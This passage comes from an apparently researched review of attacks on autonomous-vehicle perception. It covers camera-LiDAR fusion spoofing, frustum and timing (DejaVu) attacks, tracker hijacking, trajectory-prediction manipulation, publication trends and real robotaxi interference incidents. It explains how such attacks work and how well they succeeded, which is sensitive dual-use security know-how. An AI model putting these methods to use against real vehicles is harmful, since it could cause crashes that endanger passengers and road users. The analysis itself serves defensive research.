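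These rates may overstate how often the detector missed the car entirely. Tu and colleagues counted a car as detected only if the detector's box had an IoU above 0.7 with the correct box, so a badly placed box counted as a miss. The attack was much weaker when prepared on the other dataset, with success rates of 17% and 18%.

The false objects sometimes appeared far behind the car that carried the roof object. A pixel shows an object's direction but not its distance, so a network that projects image features into three dimensions can attach them to LiDAR points much farther along the same line. Training on attacked data and reducing noise in the features cut the rate of hidden cars on Xenith from 43% to 4%. The rate of false objects fell only from 12% to 8%, because they were partly caused by how the network matched pixels to points.

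#### Adding radar

Cao and colleagues suggested that adding radar might make their attack harder, but warned that an object's shape affects radar too. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, the passive radar paper mentioned earlier, Zhu and colleagues deceived all three sensors with one type of object, which Khan and colleagues classify as a combination of a reflective object and an adversarial pattern. According to the paper's abstract, two small objects were enough to keep a vehicle continuously hidden from the perception system of a real test vehicle. This is stronger physical evidence than the miniature cone, and it means a vote among three sensors offers no protection if the same object can fool them all.

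### One false sensor that decides the result

An attacker does not always have to deceive every sensor. A camera's correct detection of a real car can help a false LiDAR detection pass the overlap rule.

A box in a camera image fixes an object's direction but not its distance. The object could be anywhere in a region, called a frustum, that starts at the camera and widens with distance. The frustum attack (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) places a few tens of false LiDAR points in a real object's frustum, so the LiDAR's detector finds a second object at the wrong distance. When the software projects the second object's box onto the image, it overlaps the camera's correct box around the real object.

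A simplified calculation shows how much error the overlap rule allows. An object's width and height in the image shrink in proportion to its distance. If the real car is at distance $d$, the false car is the same size at distance $d'$, and their boxes have the same center, then:

$$\text{IoU} = \left(\frac{\min(d, d')}{\max(d, d')}\right)^2$$

With a threshold of 0.5 and a real car 20 meters away, a false car between about 14 and 28 meters away would match the camera's box. Requiring the sensors to agree, which is meant to block false objects, would not block this one because the sensors agree on its direction and the camera has no independent measurement of its distance.

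The attack also suits LiDAR spoofing because it works within a frustum and doesn't require moving points sideways. Spoofing cannot do that, which seriously limits attempts to make a car appear in an empty lane. A frustum attacker must still control the points' distance, which random pulse timing makes difficult.

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton and colleagues tested the attack on three LiDAR-only designs and five fusion models, which combined the sensors at the level of labels, features or tracks. The attack compromised every kind of system they tested and required no knowledge of the perception software. They concluded that the weakness is systematic.

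#### Attacking through the camera alone

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked camera-LiDAR fusion through the camera alone. They chose the camera because it usually contributes less than LiDAR to three-dimensional detection, so a successful attack through it would seriously challenge the idea that a second sensor protects the first. For one group of fusion models, a patch attached to a vehicle made the detector miss that vehicle.

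Tu and colleagues found that, on Xenith, optimizing the roof object against the camera alone worked as well as optimizing it against both sensors. On KITTI, the camera-only attack was about four-fifths as successful as the combined attack.

Late fusion can prevent this attack. If the LiDAR's own detector finds the car and the software accepts a detection from either sensor, no pattern on the car can remove the LiDAR detection. Early fusion produces no separate LiDAR detection, and misleading image features can outweigh an accurate scan.

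### Sensors that are out of step

Fusion software combines a camera image and a LiDAR scan as if they showed the same moment. With a LiDAR that scans 10 times a second, a car moving at 10 meters per second travels 1 meter between scans. If the software combines a new image with the previous scan, the car's positions in the two differ by 1 meter.

Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) exploited this in an attack they call DejaVu, described in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*. The attacker leaves the measurements unchanged but makes old data appear current. They tested it on two early-fusion detectors by delaying one or both sensors in recorded data. The table gives their scores for detecting cars, in mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with missed, false and misplaced objects:

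| Delay | MVXNet on KITTI | BEVFusion on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Camera, one frame | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| LiDAR, one frame | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| Both, one frame | 9.7 | 9.6 |

The last row suggests that old LiDAR data lowered the scores more than the mismatch between the sensors did. When both sensors were one frame late, their data matched again, yet MVXNet's score did not recover and BEVFusion's fell further. Apparently, MVXNet relied almost entirely on the LiDAR for position, and BEVFusion got some help from up-to-date camera images.

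A detector can also score low because it finds cars but puts them in slightly the wrong place. KITTI's standard test counts a car as detected only if its predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the correct one. If a 4.5-meter-long car moves forward 1 meter, its old and new boxes have an IoU of just 0.64, so a detector that reports the car's old position gets no credit. Such an error could be harmless for a car far ahead but dangerous for one about to cross the vehicle's path. It is also puzzling that BEVFusion's score stayed at 30.5 whether the LiDAR was one frame late or five, since a longer delay should put moving cars farther from their true positions.

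Object tracking, by contrast, was more sensitive to delays in the camera than in the LiDAR. A camera delay of three frames cut one tracker's accuracy score for cars from 82.1 to 22.1, while a LiDAR delay of five frames left it at 80.5. When both sensors were five frames late, the score was 80.9, so the mismatch between them did matter for this tracker. A designer therefore cannot protect a vehicle by securing the timing of only the sensor its detector depends on most.

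An attacker with access to the vehicle's internal network, for example through a service port, a flaw in the entertainment system or a compromised supplier, can disturb the clocks that the sensors share, change the time labels on their data, or impersonate a sensor and resend old measurements. These attacks require much more access than attacks with a sticker or a roadside laser. Shahriar and colleagues tested changes to the time labels on three small networked computers that stood in for a camera, a LiDAR and the fusion software. After they shifted the LiDAR's labels by five seconds, the software paired images with the wrong scans.

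The researchers also ran the impersonation attack against Autoware in a closed-loop simulation of a district of Tokyo. In one case, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on at an intersection. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. The old scans also corrupted the car's estimate of its position, and the car ran into a curb. These are individual demonstrations without a success rate, and the researchers did not test a physical vehicle.

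Zhang and colleagues delayed BEVFusion's LiDAR data by one second, which made it miss a vehicle 10 meters ahead. That delay was ten times as long as a typical gap between scans. A car at 30 mph covers 13 meters in one second, so the old scan showed a substantially different scene. An attacker outside the vehicle might be able to cause a shorter delay. Khan and colleagues list a 2023 attack called SlowLiDAR, which uses altered inputs to make LiDAR detection take longer. If the time labels remain correct, however, the fusion software can at least detect that the result is old.

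### The phantom pedestrian in the 2026 simulation

Khan and colleagues argue in their survey that sensor fusion has become a target, and in April 2026 they supported this with a simulated attack on both a camera and a LiDAR. The attacker projects infrared light that the camera registers as a pedestrian, and sends false signals that make the LiDAR register points in the same place. The two effects would have to coincide to within roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds. In the simulation, the detector reported the nonexistent pedestrian with a confidence score of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

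The researchers only simulated the two signals. They cut pictures of real pedestrians out of KITTI images and pasted them into other scenes, adjusting the size and lighting to fit. They then added a cluster of LiDAR points with the density and spread of a real pedestrian. The simulation therefore assumed that an attacker could produce both signals. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this and list several physical obstacles, including the infrared filters on car cameras, blurring over distance, and the precise timing needed to spoof a LiDAR. They do not claim that the attack would work on a road.

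It is also unclear whether the camera contributed anything. The paper calls the detector a "PointPillars fusion model", but PointPillars was published in 2019 as a LiDAR-only detector, and the paper's own background section describes it that way. Khan and colleagues do not explain how they added camera data. If they used the standard version, the pasted picture had no effect on the score, and the result shows only that a LiDAR detector recognizes a realistic set of pedestrian points, which researchers had already established with LiDAR spoofing.

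The paper does not report how the detector scored with only the picture or only the false points, so it is unclear whether the attack needed both. If the points alone had also scored 0.74, the camera would have been irrelevant. The paper shows one scene, which it calls representative, and gives no success rate over many scenes.

Regardless of this experiment, if two sensors both deliver realistic and matching evidence of a pedestrian, a fusion system that uses only data from that moment has no basis for rejecting it, and rejecting it would be dangerous if the pedestrian were real. The difficult question is whether an attacker can produce matching signals on a road, which the simulation assumed was possible.

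### Whether fusion helps the attacker

Khan and colleagues conclude that attackers exploit the redundancy meant to make vehicles safe, and Li and colleagues list fragile fusion among the problems researchers have overlooked. Some of the evidence supports this view. DejaVu's mismatched pairs require more than one sensor, and the distant false objects that Tu and colleagues found came partly from matching pixels to LiDAR points. On Xenith, adding a camera raised the best attack's success rate from 33% to 50%.

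In other attacks, fusion failed to help, but removing the camera would not have made the car safer either. The altered cone fooled the LiDAR's detector, so a car with only that sensor would have hit it too. The frustum attack also worked on LiDAR-only systems.

Fusion defeats many attacks on a single sensor. In tests by Tu and colleagues, it removed most of the effect of the object designed to fool LiDAR, and Shen and colleagues found that it usually kept false GPS positions from pushing Apollo off the road. With late fusion that accepts a detection from either sensor, a sticker that hides a pedestrian from the camera has no effect as long as the LiDAR's detector still finds the pedestrian.

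The benefit of sensor fusion depends on the design and on which sensor the attacker can reach. Khan and colleagues fairly criticize studies that demonstrate an attack on one sensor and then recommend fusion without testing it. The comparison by Tu and colleagues is more informative than most because it includes the same kind of attack with and without the second sensor. It shows that adding the second sensor can make a vehicle harder to attack through its LiDAR but easier to attack overall.

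## When a false reading changes how the vehicle drives

A false object that gets through sensor fusion must still pass through tracking, prediction and planning before the car brakes for it. Each stage can discard the error, pass it on or enlarge it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues mapped the routes an error can take in a System Error Propagation Graph.

### What an error needs to reach the brakes

The graph starts with an attack, such as false laser pulses, and ends with a physical result, such as hard braking. In between are errors inside the software, such as a nonexistent car in the detector's output. Each link has a condition that must hold for the error to spread. Most of the conditions concern four properties of the error, which Zhang, Luo and colleagues rate on three-step scales:

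| Property | One end of the scale | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The attacker cannot control the error | The attacker controls it reliably |
| Continuity | The error affects a single frame | The error affects every frame |
| Intensity | The error looks like an ordinary fault | The error is much larger than ordinary faults |
| Distance | Close enough to force an immediate response | Too far away to affect the vehicle directly |

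An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames cannot get the top rating for continuity. An attack needs at least a medium continuity rating to corrupt an object's track and a high rating to corrupt its predicted path. In both cases, the error must also change over time. Hard braking or a collision requires an error close to a moving vehicle.

The precision an attacker needs depends partly on the planner. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) found errors that hardly lowered standard perception scores but made two planners fail in a simulator. These errors were isolated among the planners' possible inputs, so a slightly different error might not cause a failure. A planner trained to imitate human driving may be less tolerant of errors. *EMPERROR* (2024) found that one such planner was vulnerable to rare but plausible errors,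 modeled on those of three camera-based detectors.

### A false car nearby and a false car approaching

The most direct way to use false laser pulses is to make a stationary car appear just ahead of the victim. Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider this often impractical because a close object is hard to fake. The number of LiDAR points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance, so if a car 8 meters away returns 2,000 points, the same car 40 meters away returns only about 80. A distant car is easier to fake because it needs fewer points, but at city speeds a stationary car 40 meters away does not require hard braking.

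A false car that moves can get around this problem. The tracker calculates the car's speed from its changing position, and the prediction software extends that motion into the future. If the false car appears to be 30 meters away and approaching at 15 meters per second, the software will predict that it arrives in two seconds, so the planner may brake immediately.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested how the frustum attack affects tracking and prediction. In a scene with a real car 35 meters away, they simulated ten clusters of 65 false points behind it. Over two seconds, they moved the clusters so that a car seemed to accelerate toward the victim. The tracker accepted eight of the ten detections, and the predicted path led to a collision about one second later. In a highway scene, five false clusters in one second made the car ahead seem to pull away. Adaptive cruise control could speed up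 in response and close the real gap.

Neither test included a planner, so neither shows what the car would have done. The team also ran Apollo on recorded simulator data, with a false object between the victim and the car ahead, and Apollo braked to a stop in its lane. They had planned to put false objects behind the car ahead as well. They dropped that plan because Apollo hardly took evasive action even when they aimed a simulated car straight at it and gave the software that car's true position.

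Faking an approaching car also requires the targeted LiDAR to have predictable timing. Zhang, Luo and colleagues think existing equipment can make the false car move and persist as needed. But if the LiDAR randomizes its pulse timing, the false points can shift by several meters or more, which makes a smooth approach very hard to fake. The LiDAR in the closed-loop false-wall test did not randomize its timing.

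### How a tracker discards errors and magnifies them

Trackers ignore brief detection errors by waiting before they create or delete a track. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives recommended settings for a camera that records 30 frames per second. The tracker creates a track after detecting an object in six frames and deletes it after 60 frames without a match. An attacker therefore has to make a false object appear for a fifth of a second before the tracker starts following it, or hide a real one for two seconds before the tracker drops it.

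Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack that only hides an object needs a success rate of over 98%, because one detection in 60 frames can keep the track alive. Even 98% may not be enough. If the attack works in each frame with probability $f$, independently of the others, then:

$$P(\text{object hidden for 60 frames}) = f^{60}$$

If successive frames were independent, an attack that hides the object in 98% of frames would hide it for the full two seconds only 30% of the time, and one that hides it in 90% of frames would do so 0.2% of the time. Successive frames are not really independent, so an attacker's actual chances would be better.

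#### Moving a track instead of deleting it

Jia and colleagues developed an attack, called tracker hijacking, that exploits the tracker's own error correction. The tracker estimates each object's speed, predicts where the object will be in the next frame, and looks for a detection nearby. The attack uses a pattern that hides the real detection and creates a false one slightly to the side, close enough for the tracker to match it to the same object. The tracker then calculates that the object is moving sideways.

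A small shift can produce a large false speed because the frames are close together. At 30 frames per second, a sideways shift of 0.3 meters between two frames corresponds to 9 meters per second. If the tracker adopts a quarter of that speed, the track will be more than 2 meters off after one second. Once the track has moved far enough, detections of the real object no longer match it. The tracker can then keep the false track for two seconds, and it waits six frames before starting a new track for the real object.

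The team tested this by digitally altering 20 video clips. In half, the attack tried to make a parked car seem to move into the road, and in the other half, to make a car ahead seem to leave. Attacking three consecutive frames succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% of the time for an attack that only hid the car. An attack counted as successful if the real car no longer matched any existing track. The tests did not include a vehicle responding to the result.

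The parked-car version looks more dangerous because a false car can remain in the lane for two seconds, long enough to cause hard braking. In the other version, the real car ahead is missing for only a fifth of a second. A vehicle at 30 mph travels 2.7 meters in that time, which would matter mainly if the two cars were already very close. Jia and colleagues note that real systems often wait less time before deleting a track. This shortens the life of a false track but makes it easier to erase a real object by hiding it.

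*ControlLoc* (2024) later presented a physical version of tracker hijacking that doesn't require the attacker to know the tracking algorithm.

#### Losing a car that the detector still sees

The tracker can also lose an object that the detector finds in every frame. In the label-switching test by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, the detector labeled a car as a motorcycle. The tracker handled cars and motorcycles separately, so it started a new track for the "motorcycle" and dropped the car's track after half a second. At that point, the new track was still too short for the prediction software to use.

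This attack is easier than hiding the car, since the detector only has to give the wrong label. Apollo and Autoware may share some of the weakness, because both use different tracking settings for different types of object and are less likely to match a detection to a track of another type. But the test was a single demonstration on edited data, and the result depends on the particular tracker and prediction software. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its system to keep an object's history when its label changes, which addresses the same problem.

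### Small errors in position, large errors in prediction

Prediction software estimates several seconds of movement from a short history, so it can turn a small error into a large one. An attacker can exploit this without deceiving any sensor. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) calculated how an attacker could drive near a victim's car so that the victim's software would mispredict the attacker's path. The attacker's car stayed within 1 meter of a normal path and within normal limits of speed and acceleration.

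Across ten combinations of prediction models and datasets, these small deviations raised the average prediction error by about 150%. In 62% of attacks, the predicted path was off by more than half a lane width. But on one dataset, the share of errors that large fell from 54% for a single prediction to 22% when the attack had to mislead six predictions over three seconds. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used a model of vehicle motion to generate realistic paths. These caused a simulated car to drive off the road or into other vehicles.

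#### A parked car that seems to pull out

*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar error caused by cardboard placed around a parked car. The cardboard added points to the LiDAR scan, which made the detector misjudge the car's position and heading. If the parked car's position seems to jump by 1 meter in half a second, the prediction software may calculate that the car is moving at 2 meters per second. The two models the team examined were most sensitive to an error in the latest frame, so the team concentrated the attack on one point along the victim's route.

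In tests on 100 recorded scenes, the team reports a "collision rate" of up to 63%. This rate measures how often the parked car's predicted path crossed the victim's planned path, not how often the cars actually collided. The researchers also drove a test car past a parked Tesla at 5 and 10 km/h, with the Tesla on the left or the right. They then ran the recorded data through the driving software and counted an attack as successful if the planned path changed by more than 1 meter. The attack succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, while randomly placed cardboard never did.

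The attack depended heavily on where the cardboard was placed. In one setup it worked five times out of five, but moving the cardboard by 0.1 meters reduced this to three, and moving it by 0.3 meters reduced it to one. The attacker also needed full knowledge of the victim's detection, tracking and prediction models.

#### When the car misjudges its own position

An error in the car's own position can affect every object around it. Sensors measure where an object is relative to the car, and the software adds the car's estimated position to place the object on a map:

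$$p = (x + e) + r$$

Here $x$ is the car's true position, $e$ is the error in its estimate, $r$ is the object's position relative to the car, and $p$ is where the software places the object. The formula leaves out rotation for simplicity. A constant error puts objects in the wrong place on the map, perhaps across a lane line, but does not change their estimated speeds. But if the error grows by half a meter in half a second, every object seems to move an extra 1 meter per second.

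In the position test by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, an error of less than 1 meter was enough to cause a dangerous false prediction, even though detection and tracking worked normally. An attacker might cause such an error remotely by falsifying GPS or inertial readings. But only certain errors lead to dangerous predictions, and real GPS spoofing is often too imprecise to produce a specific error.

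### What real driving software tolerates

Researchers often test attacks by connecting a published detector, tracker and prediction model. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that complete driving software handles errors in ways these simplified systems do not, and give three examples from Apollo:

- It smooths an object's recorded path before predicting where the object will go, which weakens the effect of sudden jumps.
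- It may make no prediction for an object that is not moving fast enough. The researchers conclude that Apollo would not predict a path for the parked car in the cardboard attack.
- It uses the kind of neural network that Zhang, Hu and colleagues attacked only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise it relies mainly on the lanes.

These features make some attacks harder but do not rule them out. Zhang, Hu and colleagues reproduced their attack in a simulation of Apollo 6.0. In their main example, a car driving beside the victim strayed at most half a meter from its normal path over three seconds, and the prediction model forecast that it would change lanes. Under Apollo's planning rules, the victim would have tried to brake at 12 meters per second squared, which is harder than most cars can.

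Tolerance also has drawbacks. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues smoothed every path without retraining the models, prediction errors fell by 13% under attack but rose by 28% in normal driving. Adding map data to one model worked better, reducing errors by 31% under attack and 22% in normal driving. Ignoring slow objects is risky because a parked car that really does pull out starts slowly.

The planning rules can be a weakness. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe work by Wan and others, who found places where ordinary objects made planners brake or take a detour unnecessarily. The car may stop even when its sensors report such an object accurately. Zhang, Luo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an attacker could put false objects in similar places off the road and so not need to fake one directly in front of the car.

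### Why the same error can be harmless or dangerous

A false obstacle just ahead is dangerous in most traffic, but many other errors matter only in particular scenes. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore distinguishes perception errors that change how the planner compares possible actions from those that do not. For example, when a car is moving forward, missing an obstacle behind it is usually much less serious than missing one in front.

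A misread speed limit has no immediate effect if traffic is already moving slowly, and the car may be able to check the sign against a map. A missed stop sign is more likely to cause a crash, but only if another road user is crossing. Whether an attack works can also depend on the car's speed. In *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested three stop-sign attacks in a simulated driving system. Two never made the car run the sign, and the third did so at 10 mph but not at 15 to 30 mph.

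The effect of a delay depends on how quickly the distance between two vehicles is changing. If the software treats old data as current, the error in the distance is:

$$\Delta d = v_{\text{closing}} \, \tau$$

where $v_{\text{closing}}$ is the speed at which the vehicles are approaching each other and $\tau$ is the delay. Suppose the car is traveling at 30 mph and its data is half a second old. The distance to a car ahead at the same speed is still correct. A stopped car is 6.7 meters closer than the software calculates, and a car approaching at 30 mph is 13.4 meters closer. Sensor timing attacks are therefore most dangerous when another vehicle is approaching or crossing the car's path.

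If a vehicle wrongly detects another car changing lanes, the error affects how it drives only if the other car seems to be moving into its path. An attacker has to create such a scene or wait for one, and a success rate measured in a chosen scene does not measure how often such scenes occur on the road.

### What the graph leaves out

Zhang, Luo and colleagues built the graphs by hand. For every attack, two experts each drew a graph independently and then resolved their differences. The team also had the language model GPT-5 draft graphs from the papers. About two-thirds of these drafts had no structural errors, but experts still had to check them. Newer models may make fewer errors.

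Fifteen specialists in vehicle security then reviewed the method, each judging the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every measure of accuracy, but only 53% approved of how the graphs handled uncertainty, the lowest score in the study. The reviews covered only 13 of 38 categories of attack. Researchers who assessed graphs of their own attacks may also have been less skeptical than other reviewers would be.

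The low score for uncertainty points to the graph's main limitation. The graph shows whether an error could reach the brakes, but not how likely that is. If a route has four links and each holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, the attack succeeds 41% of the time. If each holds half the time, it succeeds 6% of the time. The graph could look the same in both cases. Zhang, Luo and colleagues chose to keep the graph simple and qualitative, and say it should complement realistic experiments, not replace them.

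## How far the published and field record shows a shift

Khan and colleagues call the turn toward sensor fusion "a fundamental shift" in the security of self-driving vehicles. In a more popular account, attackers started with stickers on stop signs and later moved on to the sensors. Both claims are partly about dates and numbers, so they can be checked against the published studies.

### Sensor spoofing came first

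| Year | Attack | What the attacker falsified |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A University of Texas team takes control of a drone | GPS |
| 2013 | Researchers fool recognition models with altered image files | No sensor, only the file |
| 2015 | Petit and colleagues blind a camera and relay laser pulses to a LiDAR | Camera and LiDAR, separately |
| 2016 | Yan, Xu and Liu jam and spoof driver-assistance sensors | Radar, ultrasonic sensors and cameras, separately |
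| 2017 | Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign | Camera |
| 2018 | Eykholt's group hides stop signs from object detectors | Camera |
| 2019 | Cao, Zhou and colleagues compute the best positions for false laser points | LiDAR |
| 2020 | FusionRipper pushes a car's estimated position off the road | GPS, to corrupt a fused estimate |
| 2021 | Cao, Wang and colleagues reshape a traffic cone | Camera and LiDAR together |
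| 2021 | The frustum attack places false points behind or in front of a real car | LiDAR, to mislead camera-LiDAR fusion |
| 2024 | Zhu, Miao and colleagues hide a vehicle with small objects | Camera, LiDAR and radar together |
| 2025 | DejaVu passes off old data as current | Timing of camera and LiDAR data |
| 2026 | A simulated phantom pedestrian appears to two sensors | Camera and LiDAR together |

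Researchers took over a drone with false GPS signals five years before the attack on cameras that used stickers on stop signs. By then, they had also spoofed LiDAR, radar and ultrasonic sensors. The only reason to doubt this order is the 2013 work on altered images, but that work changed image files and did not yet attack a camera.

The studies from 2015 and 2016 each covered several kinds of sensor, so the number of sensors in a paper is a poor measure of progress. In those studies, researchers attacked the sensors one at a time. From 2020 onward, some researchers targeted the estimate that the software makes by combining data from several sensors.

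Between those two stages, sensor spoofing and visual attacks began to merge. In 2019, Cao, Zhou and colleagues used the method of the sticker attacks to place their false laser points, though they still attacked only one sensor. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe another combined attack, by Zhu and others, which pairs a printed pattern with sound aimed at the camera's stabilizer. The detector fails only when the sound accompanies the pattern, so an attacker could leave the pattern in public view and choose which car to fool.

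Purely visual attacks continued after these others began. New work in 2026 includes the striped patterns that mislead stereo cameras and the image changes that redirect end-to-end planners. Sandeep Gupta and Roberto Passerone reviewed attacks on vehicle vision systems that year, covering LiDAR, radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras. In *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, Laskov (2026) picks out two examples from their review, both visual. In one, a flashlight turns a 30 km/h sign into an 80 km/h sign. In the other, a T-shirt print hides the person wearing it.

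Some recent attacks are hard to classify as attacks on one sensor or on several. In *Blinded by the Beam*, Solanki and colleagues falsified only the camera's input, using a fixed laser beam that needs no adjustment during the attack. They found that the beam makes the camera worse at recognizing objects and also disturbs the step that combines camera and LiDAR data.

### The trend in Khan's 48 studies

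Khan and colleagues collected 48 studies published from 2019 to 2025. They report that 41 interfere with the sensor's input and that 7 concern fusion, although another passage in the survey gives 6. Only 15 of the 48 include real-world tests. The survey detects "growing interest" in fusion attacks, but its own list of studies, sorted by year, gives little support for that:

| Main target | 2019–2022 | 2023 | 2024–2025 |
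|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| LiDAR | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Radar | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sensor fusion | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 8 | 15 |

Fusion is the subject of 5 of the 25 studies up to 2022 and 2 of the 23 after that. These numbers are too small to show a trend in either direction, since four more papers on fusion after 2022 would have turned the fall into a rise.

The list's apparent move from cameras to LiDAR comes entirely from 2023, when it has six LiDAR studies and no camera studies. Camera studies fall from 11 in the years through 2022 to 6 in the years after, while LiDAR studies rise from 6 to 11. In 2024 and 2025, cameras are slightly ahead again. Two of the six LiDAR studies from 2023 appeared at the same conference and had overlapping teams, and both concern poisoned training data, not false signals.

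Even the years are uncertain, because Khan and colleagues date most studies by when they appeared at a conference, which can be a year after their first release. *MadRadar* and *Fusion is Not Enough*, for example, were both available in 2023, but the survey counts them under 2024.

The LiDAR studies also cover attacks other than spoofing. By the survey's classification, 9 of the 17 examine attacks that interfere with the sensor or its data, and the other 8 examine attacks that use physical objects. The first group grew from 3 studies through 2022 to 6 afterward, and the second grew from 3 to 5. Even a real shift from cameras to LiDAR would therefore only partly be a shift from altered scenes to false signals.

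The number of multi-sensor attacks depends on what counts as one. Three of the seven fusion studies, including FusionRipper and the frustum attack, falsify a single sensor's data and rely on the fusion software to accept the error. The other four falsify data from two or three sensors. The survey classifies a 2021 attack by Li and others under LiDAR, although the attacker falsifies satellite positions. The car uses those positions to correct its LiDAR scans for its own movement, so a false position distorts the point cloud. Because the error spreads from one sensor's data to another's, this could reasonably count as a multi-sensor attack.

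### What the reviews leave out

The survey's 2019 start date excludes most of the period covered by the claimed progression. Khan and colleagues cite the 2015 camera and LiDAR tests as background but do not count them, and the first sticker attacks on road signs also came before 2019. The 48 studies they do count seem to show a progression because camera and LiDAR attacks both begin in 2019 and the first fusion attack follows a year later, but that 2019 beginning reflects the survey's choice of start date.

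The search method adds to the effect. Khan and colleagues searched for terms such as "LiDAR spoofing", "camera spoofing" and "radar spoofing", but their search string did not include GPS or ultrasonic sensors. They found 124 candidate papers, rejected 46 as off topic and then removed another 30, with drones among the excluded subjects. These limits are sensible for a survey of how road vehicles perceive their surroundings, but they filter out much of the work on satellite spoofing, the oldest kind of attack in the dated table.

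Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed a broader set of 121 papers from 2015 to 2025, which also covers drones, ground robots, satellite receivers, inertial sensors and defenses. Researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization, or 7%, against a system that combines sensors. The other 55 might also work against such a system, but nobody had tested them on one.

The 7% is a share of attacks that researchers tested in a particular way, while the 15% is the share of papers in Khan's review that concern fusion, so the two figures are not comparable. Adding the two reviews together would count some studies, including FusionRipper, twice. In both reviews, work on fusion is a small minority.

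They also agree about which attacks are rarest. Zhang, Luo and colleagues list three papers on objects that disappear from both camera and LiDAR, but they count coordinated attacks on camera and LiDAR, and on satellite and inertial sensors, among those that researchers have barely explored. Coordinated attacks need two matching false signals, which an attack using a single shaped object does not.

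#### Why researchers publish what they do

A count of papers measures what researchers chose to study and managed to publish, which depends heavily on equipment. Khan and colleagues give this as one reason for the lack of fusion studies. Studying an attack on several sensors may require expensive hardware, a simulator that models the physics of each sensor, or access to a commercial vehicle whose fusion software is secret. Existing simulators were built for developing driving software and have no ready-made way to model an infrared laser saturating a camera or a false pulse entering a LiDAR. Road tests also require a closed track, a safety driver and an instrumented car.

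Skills are similarly divided. A group that can build a laser spoofer may not know how to compute an adversarial pattern, and a machine learning group may have no laboratory for testing one. Khan and colleagues also blame a widespread assumption that redundancy makes fusion secure, which gives researchers less reason to test it.

Researchers also tend to reuse the equipment and data of earlier studies. Nearly all the early LiDAR spoofing studies attacked the same Velodyne model, and Khan and colleagues criticize the field's heavy reliance on the KITTI recordings. KITTI has camera and LiDAR data but no radar, which may partly explain why radar studies are scarce. A cheap device or a convenient dataset can therefore lead to a burst of papers on one sensor, even if that sensor has not become easier or more attractive to attack.

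Successful attacks are also easier to publish than failed ones. The commercial sign-recognition test, in which most patterns failed, is an exception. People who intend to use an attack have no reason to publish it, so these counts don't show what criminals or governments can do.

### Interference with cars on the road

A short search of news from 2025 and 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone maliciously falsifying or jamming the sensors of a robotaxi or a driver-assistance car. This is only weak evidence that no such attacks occurred. The search did not cover the incident reports that companies file with the US road safety agency, NHTSA, and with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. It also left out GPS interference with cars in Russia, Israel and the Gulf, where cases may be more likely.

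The nearest case is cargo theft. Thieves on US highways have used GPS spoofing to steal millions of dollars' worth of goods bound for data centers, according to RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026), which passes on a report by Ars Technica. The spoofing was presumably meant to mislead whoever was tracking the cargo, and there is no sign that it changed how a vehicle drove.

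People do interfere with robotaxis, usually by much simpler means. In Denver, police believe one man has thrown eggs at Waymo's cars about 30 times since the company began offering rides there in September 2026. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports that he also blocked the cars with his own car and with traffic cones. Egg on a lens could obscure a camera's view, but the complaint is about cleaning bills of up to $2,000 and cars taken out of service, not driving errors. *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same* (Hong, 2026) describes a prank in which 50 people ordered Waymos to the same dead-end street in San Francisco. Every sensor was working, but the company suspended rides until the next morning.

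An attacker may not bother with spoofing when a person can stop the car by standing in front of it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* describes two men who stopped a Waymo in San Francisco on May 9, 2026, and smashed it with a passenger inside. The car reportedly stayed where it was after one of them grabbed the bumper. An injection attack with a false pedestrian might also have held the car in place, but it would have taken a laser and a good deal of skill.

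Another group of incidents consists of ordinary failures. *Дым? Пожар? Отлично, роботакси едет прямо на таран* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Amazon was rewriting the software of its Zoox robotaxis after smoke had "blinded" them. Earlier in the year, a malfunction led China to stop granting new robotaxi permits, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). Neither case involved an attacker, but the first shows that smoke alone can block a vehicle's view of the road.

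#### What the silence can mean

Attacks on car sensors may in fact be very rare. They take equipment and preparation, they offer little profit, and there are easier ways to stop a robotaxi. Experts Hong consulted expect attackers to target the systems around the cars, such as their communications, before the cars themselves. The lack of reported attacks does not show that cars are immune, since two of the patterns in the commercial test hid a stop sign from a production car every time.

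Attacks may also happen without anyone recognizing them. A false laser pulse leaves no mark on the car, and if the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, the passenger and the company may both blame a software fault. Official statistics may not reveal these attacks either. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and May 2024, but that count would not include an attack that caused hard braking without a crash.

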